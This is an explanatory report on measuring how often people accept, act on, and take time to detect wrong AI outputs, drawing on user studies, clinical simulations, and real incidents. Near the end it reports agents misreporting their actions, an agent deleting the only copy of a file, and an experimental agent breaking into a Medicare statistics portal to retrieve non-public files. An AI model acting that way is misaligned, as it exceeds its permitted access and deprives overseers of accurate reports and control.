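Opening a cited page and reading the relevant passage counts as checking, as does looking the answer up elsewhere, but rereading the AI's answer does not.

People can accept a wrong answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. The false acceptance rate is the sum of the two:

False acceptance rate = (unchecked errors that people accept + checked errors that people miss) ÷ all wrong answers

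Suppose a second invented office receives 100 wrong drafts, all with citations. Its reviewers check 30 of them and miss the error in 10. They accept the other 70 without checking. The false acceptance rate is (70 + 10) ÷ 100, or 80%.

If the office trained its reviewers to find every error in the drafts they checked, the rate would fall only to 70%. If it persuaded them to check 60 drafts with the same skill as before, they would accept 40 unchecked errors and miss 20 others, so the rate would fall to 60%. This assumes that the additional errors are no harder to find, but they might be if reviewers were already checking the drafts that looked most suspicious.

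The false acceptance rate alone doesn't show which remedy an office needs. In the original office, where the rate was 60%, reviewers might have accepted 60 of 100 errors unchecked and caught the 40 they checked. Or they might have accepted 40 unchecked and missed 20 of the 60 they checked. Better training would make no difference in the first case, but could help reviewers catch up to 20 more errors in the second.

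Kim and colleagues logged clicks, so the same split can be made with real data. The numbers of accepted answers are calculated from the percentages.

| Wrong answers that came with sources | Cases | Accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant opened no source | 462 | 350 | 75.8% |
| Participant opened at least one source | 154 | 97 | 63.0% |
| Total | 616 | 447 | 72.6% |

Participants had opened no source for almost four fifths of the wrong answers they accepted. But opening a source also helped less than it had in the invented office. Participants who opened one still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 80.5% of the wrong answers that came without sources. Clicks record whether someone opened a page, but not whether they read it or found the relevant passage.

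Opening a source may not have caused the difference between 75.8% and 63.0%, because participants chose whether to open one. Those who opened a source for a wrong answer also rated the answer's justification lower than those who did not, at 4.08 out of 7 compared with 4.87. They may have doubted the answer before they opened the source, or come to doubt it because of what they read.

Participants who opened a source also did better when Theta was right. They accepted 81.7% of the right answers, compared with 74.8% for those who didn't open one. If opening a source had merely been a sign of general suspicion, they would probably have accepted fewer right answers than the others.

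### How often people open sources

People vary widely in how often they check sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that included sources. Those 45 people, about 15% of the sample, accounted for 57% of the answers for which anyone opened a source.

People may check more when someone is watching. Before the online experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. They checked sources for 64% of the answers that had them, compared with 26% in the online experiment. When ChatGPT was wrong and they checked its sources, they reached the right answer seven times and accepted the wrong one four times.

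The best record of ordinary behaviour comes from the Pew Research Center. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

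The 1% figure probably misses some clicks. Chapekis and colleagues counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched one of the first three sources in the overview. They collected the overviews in April, after the browsing, and Google may have changed some of the sources by then. Phones may also hide the sources until the user asks for more. Even so, the true figure would have to be many times higher to approach the rates in the experiments.

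Opening a cited source is also only one way to check an answer. Someone who reads an overview and then opens an ordinary result may be checking it, or may just want to know more. The study therefore doesn't provide a checking rate. It can't provide a false acceptance rate either, because nobody graded the overviews.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which compared several chatbots, found higher rates in a user study, though all were below 25%. ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking them about 12% of the time. Users were highly satisfied with most of the chatbots, including Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

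| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, video call | Checking a source | 64% of answers with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Clicking on at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Clicking on a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the chatbots |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation to see its web address | 10% of answers with citations |
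| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking on a source in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |

These rates are hard to compare because the studies counted different actions in different settings. Hovering over a citation takes less effort than opening it but shows only the address, which might reveal that a source is irrelevant but not whether a relevant source supports the claim. Participants in an experiment have a question to answer and nothing else to do, whereas many Google searches are about things that hardly matter.

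### What people say about checking

Surveys give a much more favourable picture. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question, 75% reported checking AI output at least some of the time, and 13% reported always doing so. The 669 people who reported checking make up about 45% of the whole sample, but that understates checking among users, because more than a third of the sample didn't use generative AI at all.

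A survey result of 75% and a log result of 10% can both be correct, because the first is a percentage of people and the second is a percentage of answers. If everyone checked one answer in ten, all of them could truthfully report that they sometimes check, but only 10% of answers would be checked. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the participants who saw citations hovered over at least one, but they did so for only 10% of the answers.

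People also mean different things by "checking". Of the people who gave Kelley and colleagues usable answers, only 25% described comparing the AI's output with other sources, which is closest to checking as defined here. Others looked at its grammar, tone or relevance. The true share who consult other sources may be higher, because the question was open-ended and people may not have mentioned everything they do.

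Some people probably also exaggerate how much they check. In a survey of researchers reported in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid references in academic papers, 86.7% claimed to verify references, yet 41.5% admitted to risky practices. *GhostCite* suggests that respondents may have overstated their diligence because they knew what was expected of them. Unlike click logs, surveys can still show why people do or don't check. Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they skipped checking when the task was unimportant, when they trusted the AI, or when checking would take up the time they were using AI to save.

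About 11% of those who gave usable answers check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This saves effort, but Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check this way may never check an answer whose errors are all hard to detect. An organisation that wants to know how many errors go unchecked therefore needs the checking rate for wrong answers specifically, because reviewers who check 30% of all answers may be checking most of the obvious errors and hardly any of the convincing ones.

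Making answers easier to check is one way to get people to check them more often. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people often ignored links to external pages, and other work in which they engaged more with evidence they could unfold inside the answer. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a data analysis tool that keeps the evidence inside the answer, where users can hover over a claim to see the steps and results behind it. In two online experiments, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate when the tool also highlighted inconsistencies between the claim and the data. The experiments measured ratings rather than decisions, and the paper makes only cautious claims about whether the tool would improve decisions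 in more realistic work.

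## Measuring whether people act on the wrong answer

A wrong answer that someone accepts but never uses usually does little harm. Researchers measure action by recording whether the person sends the message, orders the treatment or buys the product. This is harder than measuring acceptance, because the action may come days later, and the person who takes it may never have seen the AI's answer. Many studies therefore ask people what they would do, or give them a simulated task, instead of following real decisions.

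### The action rate

The action rate is the share of accepted wrong outputs that lead to an act outside the review itself. In the invented office, reviewers accepted 60 wrong drafts, and 45 of them led to an action:

Action rate = accepted wrong outputs that lead to an action ÷ all accepted wrong outputs = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

Multiplying this by the false acceptance rate gives the share of all wrong outputs that lead to an action:

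Share of wrong outputs acted on = false acceptance rate × action rate = 60% × 75% = 45%

The office could reduce the 45% by improving review, which would lower the false acceptance rate. It could also hold each letter for a day so that staff can withdraw it, which would lower the action rate even if reviewers accepted just as many errors.

The rate depends on what counts as an action. In the office, the action is sending the letter. If researchers counted only letters that led the enquirer to do something, such as pay a fee, the rate would probably be lower. The rate also depends on how long researchers watch, because staff may still send some of the 15 accepted but unsent drafts.

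Some wrong answers lead people not to act. If a letter wrongly tells a resident that her parking permit doesn't need renewing, she follows it by doing nothing, and no log will record that. Researchers can count such cases by deciding in advance what the person should do and by when, then checking whether they did it.

### Stated intentions

The cheapest method is to ask people what they would do. Alessa, Somane and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, used it in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) to study AI summaries of product reviews. They recruited 70 people, who read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries by language models. They chose summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

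People said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading the original, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The study measured intentions, not purchases. The university's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports what participants "said they would buy", but the paper's abstract describes people as 32% more likely to purchase. The 32 is a difference in percentage points, and in relative terms people were about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

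Alessa and colleagues also asked how much people would pay, and the misleading summaries raised that amount by only 4.5%. The two results are compatible, because a slight change in how much people value a product can change many undecided people's answers from no to yes. But a seller who saw only the answers about buying might overestimate how much the summaries had changed people's opinions.

The reported test statistic (χ² = 78) implies about 700 answers, or ten per person. The test treats each person's answers as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result, but such a large gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

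Summaries like these were also rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, four language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews. About 4% of the summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. Turning a positive review neutral, which might discourage people from buying, happened in 6–7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. The experiment therefore shows that a misleading summary can change what people intend to do, but not whether AI summaries raise or lower sales overall.

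*First Impressions* (2026) shows participants real product descriptions, user reviews and AI summaries one after another to measure how much each changes their intention to buy. It also examines whether people side with the summary or the reviews when the two conflict. The experiment measures purchase intent rather than actual purchases. To get closer to real purchases, researchers could give each participant a small budget and carry out one of their choices at random, so that saying yes might cost them money.

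### Simulated decisions

In a simulation, people make the kind of decision they would make at work, but researchers can plant dangerous errors without putting a patient at risk.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, which were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

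| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are for ratings, though, and a radiologist who gives the wrong rating may still order the right test.

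In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had one version with a right estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one of the two. The residents rated each case on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, and recommended a next step: annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy. Two radiologists had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

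The residents recommended the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Nearly all of this difference came from the ten residents in the earlier years of training, whose share of right recommendations fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The share for the ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. The table shows the early-stage residents' results, with each percentage based on 25 responses.

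| Type of case | Right rating, right estimate | Right rating, wrong estimate | Right next step, right estimate | Right next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 60% | 48% | 76% | 48% |
| Intermediate | 68% | 52% | 64% | 40% |
| Malignant | 44% | 16% | 92% | 48% |

When the AI gave a wrong estimate for a malignant case, these residents got the rating right in only 4 of 25 responses but the next step right in 12. So in at least eight responses, a resident misjudged the case and still recommended the right next step. Counting only wrong ratings would have overestimated the number of wrong actions. The wrong estimates still led to many more wrong next steps than right estimates did, since with right estimates the residents chose the right next step in 23 of 25 responses.

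The advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment, but the tasks were different. The residents read written findings instead of images, and each wrong estimate was off by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who understood the findings could probably see the error. Each group also had only ten residents, so a few unusually careful or careless people could have changed the results considerably.

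Training doctors in AI literacy may not be enough to protect them from wrong AI advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, which found significant automation bias in the diagnostic reasoning of physicians who used a language model. According to Sánchez, these physicians had training in AI literacy, and wrong advice from the model still misled them. Finding out whether the training helped would take a comparison with physicians who had not had it. Sánchez also cautions that such evidence comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

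Deciding what to send a patient in a simulation closely resembles doing so in practice. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the replies. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants did not address the errors adequately. If this is the range across the four errors, between 65% and 75% of the faulty drafts would have reached a patient uncorrected.

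In this simulation, sending a faulty draft counts as both accepting it and acting on it. The action rate among accepted drafts is therefore 100% by design, and the 65–75% is both the false acceptance rate and the share of wrong outputs acted on. The result can't show how often a physician in a real clinic would believe a faulty draft but never send it.

Simulations also usually give people a fixed set of information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. It instead tested a system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. A wrong suggestion at that stage could change which questions the physician asks next, and therefore what evidence the decision is based on, which a written case can't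 capture.

### Recorded acts

Records of prescriptions, sent messages or payments show what people did. But nobody planted the errors, so researchers have to establish which outputs were wrong.

The misread electrocardiograms that Schwartz and colleagues cite are an early example. Clinicians accepted about a quarter of the wrong labels, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The action rate is 40% (10 ÷ 25) if the 10% is a share of all the mislabelled recordings, and 10% if it is a share of the accepted ones. Both rates are well below the 75% in the invented office example, perhaps because a doctor who believes the label may have other reasons not to prescribe.

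Health systems that use AI to draft replies to patients can log what staff do with each draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts in three live systems. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a rate of 19.4% in the logs of 75 health professionals in New York.

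The New York figure of 19.4% is hard to interpret because the AI drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages received no response. If the figure is a share of all drafts, staff used a draft for almost every message they answered. If it is a share of answered messages, they used only about 4% of all drafts. The paper calls the figure low, which fits the second reading better.

These figures cover right and wrong drafts together, so none of them is an action rate for wrong drafts. People can also use a draft without acting on its errors. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians kept a draft's pleasantries but edited it substantially. In another, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no changes.

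To calculate the missing rate, researchers could take a random sample of drafts and ask clinicians who don't know what happened to them to mark the errors. They could then look for each error in the message that went out:

Share of wrong drafts acted on = wrong drafts whose error appears in the sent message ÷ all wrong drafts in the sample

This might be much lower than the 65–75% from the simulation, since staff in live systems leave most drafts unused. But if they mostly discard drafts that are awkward or irrelevant, they may still send many wrong drafts that are fluent.

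### How many actions the AI caused

As with acceptance, estimating how many wrong actions the AI caused takes a comparison group that handles the same cases without it.

In the invented office's two-stage trial, the AI got 100 enquiries wrong, and its answers raised the number of wrong final answers on those enquiries from 50 to 60. If three quarters of wrong final answers lead to an action, with or without the AI, there would be about 38 wrong actions without it and 45 with it. The AI's errors would then have caused a net increase of only seven or eight wrong actions, although people acted on 45 wrong drafts.

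Reviewers working alone would have been wrong on 200 of the other 900 enquiries, but with the AI's correct drafts they were wrong on only 45. Over all 1,000 enquiries, the same calculation gives about 188 wrong actions without the AI and 79 with it. The office is therefore better off with the AI, despite the harm its errors do. A study that includes only wrong outputs can measure that harm, but it can't show whether an organisation should use the system.

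The size of the effect also depends on what the comparison group sees. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues compared wrong estimates with right ones, and the early-stage residents recommended the right next step 32 percentage points less often with a wrong one. Part of this gap may exist because right estimates helped them. If they would have been right 60% of the time with no estimate, a wrong estimate lowered that rate by about 15 points and a right one raised it by about 17. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and reports that wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below it.

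In the study of product reviews, the comparison group read the original reviews and said yes 52.3% of the time. Of every 84 people who said yes after a misleading summary, about 52 would probably have said yes anyway. Counting all 84 as persuaded by the summary would greatly exaggerate its influence.

Researchers can also use comparison groups in live work. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by two readers, the standard method, or with AI support. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, the programme recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the standard group for further examination. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

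A recall is a real action, and because the trial assigned women at random, other differences between the groups are unlikely to distort the comparison. But the trial measured the combined effect of the AI's right and wrong outputs. If the AI had caused some unnecessary recalls and prevented as many others, the false-positive rate would have been the same in both groups. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare the cases where the AI was wrong with similar cases in the standard group.

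An office could run a simpler version by withholding the AI's drafts from staff for a random tenth of enquiries. The system would still write those drafts, so researchers could later find the wrong drafts in both groups and compare what staff did when they saw a wrong draft with what they did when it was withheld.

### Severity and reversibility

An action rate gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a disastrous one. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, when the AI's estimate was wrong, early-stage residents recommended the wrong next step in 13 of 25 responses to benign cases and 13 of 25 responses to malignant ones. The rates are identical, but a wrong decision may lead to an unnecessary biopsy if the lump is benign, or delay cancer treatment if it is malignant.

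One solution is to give each type of consequence a weight and add up the total:

Weighted harm = sum over all types of consequence of (number of actions × harm per action)

Reversibility needs a separate estimate from severity, because a serious mistake can be easy to undo and a small one can be permanent. Suppose the 45 wrong letters from the invented office lead to three kinds of result. Harm is measured in arbitrary units, where one unit is the trouble of writing again.

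| Result of the wrong letter | Letters | Harm per letter | Total harm | Share that correction can undo | Harm left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquirer has to write again | 30 | 1 | 30 | 0% | 30 |
| Enquirer pays a wrong fee | 12 | 10 | 120 | 90% | 12 |
| Enquirer misses an appeal deadline | 3 | 100 | 300 | 0% | 300 |
| Total | 45 | | 450 | | 342 |

The three missed deadlines account for two thirds of the harm before correction and almost nine tenths of the harm that remains after it. Stopping 20 of the letters that only make people write again would cut the office's action rate from 75% to about 42%, but would cut total harm only from 450 to 430. Stopping just the three letters about deadlines would cut the action rate only to 70%, but would cut total harm to 150.

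The last column assumes that someone finds every error in time to correct it. In the office, 18 of the 45 are still undetected on day 90, so a refund that is possible in principle may never happen.

Weighted totals depend on judgments about how much each type of action should count, and reasonable people will disagree about those weights. If each missed deadline counted for 20 units instead of 100, missed deadlines would make up less than a third of the total before correction. The total also depends heavily on a few rare events. With only three missed deadlines, the next count could be anywhere from zero to about eight by chance alone. Researchers should therefore publish the number of actions of each type alongside the total, so readers can apply their own weights.

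Experts can also judge severity before anyone acts. Hu and colleagues describe a study of 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the AI's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If staff sent a fifth of all drafts unchanged, and sent dangerous ones as often as the rest, about 1.4% of drafts would become dangerous replies. The true figure is probably lower, since staff edit many of the drafts they use. Researchers would need the action rate for dangerous drafts to find out how much lower, because an average over all wrong drafts doesn't show whether staff catch the dangerous ones more or less often than the others.

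### Agents that act without a separate human step

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, often using tools such as email, files or payment systems. It can act on its own wrong output before anyone has read it. In such cases, acceptance happens either when a person delegates the task or when they approve a particular step that the agent has asked permission to take.

Suppose the invented office replaces its drafting system with an agent that sends letters itself. The agent writes the same 1,000 letters, 100 of them wrong, and asks for approval before sending 300. These include 40 of the wrong letters, and staff approve 24 of them:

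False approval rate = wrong actions that people approve ÷ wrong actions that the agent submits for approval = 24 ÷ 40 = 60%

This matches the reviewers' old false acceptance rate, but the agent sends the other 60 wrong letters without asking. Together with the 24 approved ones, 84 of the 100 wrong letters go out, compared with 45 under the old system. The office's approval records might not show this increase. A study of agents should therefore report how many wrong actions a person is asked to approve and how many of those the person approves.

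Requiring approval for every step would close this gap but could make the approvals less careful. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that reliable oversight requires people to track the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the possible side effects of each step, often faster than they can read. This is a position paper that draws on other research, so it doesn't provide a false approval rate.

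Researchers could measure approval fatigue by planting the same harmful request at a random point in a long session, in a test environment where approving it does no damage. If people approve it more often as the 50th request than as the 5th, fatigue is a likely cause. They would also need to count false rejections, where people refuse harmless requests.

Approving a request is also different from approving what the agent then does. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and other work showing that agents can misreport what they have done. If an agent asks to "tidy the project folder" and then deletes the only copy of a file, the user could not have caught the mistake by reading the request. Counting this as a careless approval would blame the user for a fault in the system. It makes sense to calculate the false approval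 rate only from requests in which the error was visible, and to count hidden errors separately.

When users delegate tasks to an agent, researchers also have to choose whether to count decisions or actions. A user who tells an agent to clear out old records makes one decision, but the agent may delete 500 files. If 40 of those deletions are wrong, researchers will record one error if they count decisions and 40 if they count actions. Counting decisions is more useful for studying how people judge agents, and counting actions is more useful for estimating harm.

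Organisations can decide which actions need approval by considering how severe and reversible the consequences would be. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can take costly or irreversible actions, such as deleting files or making unauthorised payments. An organisation could let an agent save drafts freely but require approval before it deletes a file or transfers money. People would then see fewer, more important requests. This works only if the system recognises irreversible steps. Researchers can test this by counting how many of the agent's irreversible wrong actions triggered a request for approval.

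## Measuring how long an error stays undetected

Once someone has acted on a wrong answer, the harm often depends on how soon anyone notices. Detection latency is the time from a stated starting event until someone first recognises the error. To measure it, researchers must choose which events mark its start and end, and decide how to treat errors still undetected when the study ends.

### Choosing a clock

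Timing can start when the system produces the wrong answer, when a person accepts it, or when someone acts on it. It can stop when someone first suspects an error, when someone confirms it, when the organisation tells the people affected, or when the organisation corrects the error.

In one example from the invented office, the AI system drafts an incorrect letter six days before it goes out, and a reviewer accepts the draft two days later. Twelve days after the office sends the letter, the enquirer queries the fee. Staff confirm the mistake on day 20, write to the enquirer on day 27 and refund the money on day 34.

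| Clock starts at | Days to suspicion | Days to confirmation | Days to disclosure | Days to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 18 | 26 | 33 | 40 |
| Acceptance | 16 | 24 | 31 | 38 |
| Action | 12 | 20 | 27 | 34 |

The same error therefore lasted from 12 to 40 days, depending on where the count starts and ends. The time from action to correction is the best guide to how long harm could build up. The time from action to confirmation measures how quickly the office recognises its mistakes. Counting from production adds the days when the draft was waiting in a queue and couldn't hurt anyone.

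Suspicion is the hardest of these events to assign a date to, because people rarely write down a vague doubt. Confirmation usually leaves a record, such as an email or a corrected file, but it may come long after the first complaint. A study that measures the time until confirmation will make an office look slow to notice an error if its staff heard about the problem early but took weeks to investigate.

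### Errors that nobody has found yet

Of the 45 wrong answers that led to an action in the invented office, people found nine on day 5, nine on day 20 and nine on day 60. Among these 27, the median latency is 20 days and the mean is 28.3 days.

Both figures leave out the 18 errors that nobody had found by day 90, when observation ended. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out makes detection look faster than it is, because they are the slowest cases.

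Counting all 45 errors gives a different picture:

| After day | Errors still undetected | Share of all 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 27 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 18 | 0.4 |

The median is the first day by which people have found at least half of the errors. That is day 60, three times the median for the discovered errors alone.

A true mean is impossible to calculate until someone finds the last error. Researchers can instead calculate the mean undetected time within 90 days, which counts each unfound error as 90 days:

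Mean undetected time within 90 days = (9 × 5 + 9 × 20 + 9 × 60 + 18 × 90) ÷ 45 = 53 days

The average time to detection must be longer than this, though the two are easy to confuse. If people found all 18 remaining errors on day 365, the average would be 163 days. The median would still be 60 days, so it is the safer figure to report. But if people had found only 20 of the 45 errors, the office could say only that the median was more than 90 days.

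The choice of starting event also determines which errors the study counts. Suppose the office drafts, reviews and sends letters on the same day, so the delay starts that day whichever of the three events the study measures from. Reviewers catch 40 of the 100 wrong drafts that day, and nobody discovers the errors in the 15 accepted drafts that the office never uses.

| Clock starts at | Errors counted | Found by day 90 | Median latency |
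|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | 67 | 20 days |
| Acceptance | 60 | 27 | More than 90 days |
| Action | 45 | 27 | 60 days |

Under the production clock, errors that the office's reviewers stopped count in its favor. The acceptance clock includes 15 errors that have done no harm. If a study reports a median latency without stating when its clock started, readers can't tell which of these latencies it measured.

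### Unequal follow-up

Researchers rarely follow every error for the same length of time. If a study ends on 30 June, they will have followed a letter from January for about five months and a letter from early June for less than a month.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from medical statistics, uses whatever follow-up each case has. Each time someone finds an error, the method asks what share of the errors still undetected and still under observation have stayed undetected. It then multiplies these shares together:

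Share undetected after day t = product, over every day up to t on which someone finds an error, of (1 − errors found that day ÷ errors undetected and under observation just before)

Suppose the study follows nine of the office's wrong letters for only 30 days, and nobody queries them in that time. On day 60, people find six errors among the remaining 18 letters.

| Day | Undetected and under observation | Found | Share that stay undetected | Estimated share still undetected |
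|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 9 | 36 ÷ 45 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 36 | 9 | 27 ÷ 36 = 0.75 | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
| 60 | 18 | 6 | 12 ÷ 18 = 0.67 | 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40 |

The estimate is 40%, the same as with full follow-up. Counting the nine letters as undetected on day 60 would give 21 ÷ 45, or 47%, which is too high because it ignores the chance that someone would have found a few of the errors between day 30 and day 60. Dropping the nine letters would give 12 ÷ 36, or 33%, which is too low because it removes only letters with undetected errors.

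The method assumes that errors whose follow-up ends early are as likely to be detected later as those still being followed. This would be false if the office closed a file whenever an enquirer stopped writing, since such an enquirer is also less likely to report a mistake. It could also be false if a newer AI system had written the recent letters and its errors were harder to spot.

The result is also imprecise because it is based on only 45 errors. Even with full follow-up, the true share undetected after day 60 could be from about 27% to 55%, so the median time to detection could be later than day 60.

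### How the chance of detection changes

The detection hazard is the chance, per day, that someone finds an error that has remained undetected until then. Researchers can estimate it for each period:

Detection hazard = errors found in the period ÷ total days that undetected errors spent under observation in that period

For the first five days in the office this is 9 ÷ (45 × 5), or 4% per day.

| Period | Undetected at the start | Found | Hazard per day |
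|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–5 | 45 | 9 | 4.0% |
| Days 6–20 | 36 | 9 | 1.7% |
| Days 21–60 | 27 | 9 | 0.8% |
| Days 61–90 | 18 | 0 | 0% |

The hazard falls by about four fifths between the first period and the third, even though people found nine errors in each of the first three periods. This is because the periods get longer.

A falling hazard has at least two possible explanations. People may stop looking, because enquirers read a letter when it arrives and then file it. Or some errors may be much easier to notice than others, so the obvious ones are found early and the rest are hard to notice at any time. The hazard alone doesn't show which explanation applies, and the two need different remedies.

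The office could test them by rechecking every letter on day 30, when 27 errors are still undetected. If reviewers caught 40% of these, as they did in the original review, they would find about 11, and the share undetected would drop from 60% to about 36% in a day. If they found only one or two, the remaining errors would probably be harder to spot than average, and the office would need a different kind of check, such as comparing each letter with the original records.

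### A consultancy report with false references

Real incidents with known dates show how much different measures of detection time can diverge. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) about the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Some of the works it cited don't exist. According to Region, an Australian news site, the department first released the report in July.

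Most of the dates for what followed come from emails that DEWR released under freedom-of-information law. On 22 August the department forwarded a journalist's enquiry to Deloitte and asked for an answer that day. The journalist had heard from a welfare academic who had noticed references to two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford confirmed that she had written neither. Deloitte later acknowledged that generative AI tools had probably contributed to the errors.

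| Event | Date | Days since the date on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the final report | 4 July 2025 | 0 |
| Department sends the academic's findings to Deloitte | 22 August 2025 | 49 |
| Deloitte writes to the Department of Finance about its use of AI | 2 September 2025 | 60 |
| Deloitte supplies a corrected report | 26 September 2025 | 84 |
| Department publishes the corrected report | 3 October 2025 | 91 |
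| Department updates the report again | 3 February 2026 | 214 |

The last two dates come from DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the report.

The detection latency is at most 49 days from the date on the report, because the academic must have found the errors before the journalist wrote to the department. If the department published the report at the end of July, readers had only about three weeks to notice them. Deloitte also had to correct citations in a related statement dated 18 June, 65 days before the department's email. Even in a well-documented case, then, the latency depends on the choice of document and starting event.

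The people who had the first chance to find the errors had little time. In an email on 1 July, DEWR proposed sending its comments by the end of 2 July and having Deloitte review any changes on 3 July. In its apology that October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

An organisation may also learn of an error before it learns the cause. On 8 September the department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the false references but had never told the department that it attributed them to generative AI. This delay matters because an organisation that blames careless typing may not search its other reports for similar errors.

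The February 2026 update made further corrections. If any of them fixed mistakes from the original report, those mistakes lasted up to 214 days. A study that stopped measuring at the first corrected version would then have missed more than half of that time.

### An agent in a government portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Because the agent acted on its own, it is natural to measure the time to detection from its action.

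Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes the Australian prime minister as saying the breach happened on 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on documents released to the Australian parliament, says it happened at around 4–5am on 19 June. Both dates are right, because it was still 18 June in the United States. The table uses eastern Australian dates.

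| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
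| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| Prime minister announces it | 24 September | 97 |

The date of the public announcement comes from News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), and the other dates come from Information Age.

The prime minister criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify the government. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, then at least another 29 days to tell the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but only a faster reporting process could have shortened the second.

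The agency added a smaller delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Staff then took four more days to confirm the vulnerability.

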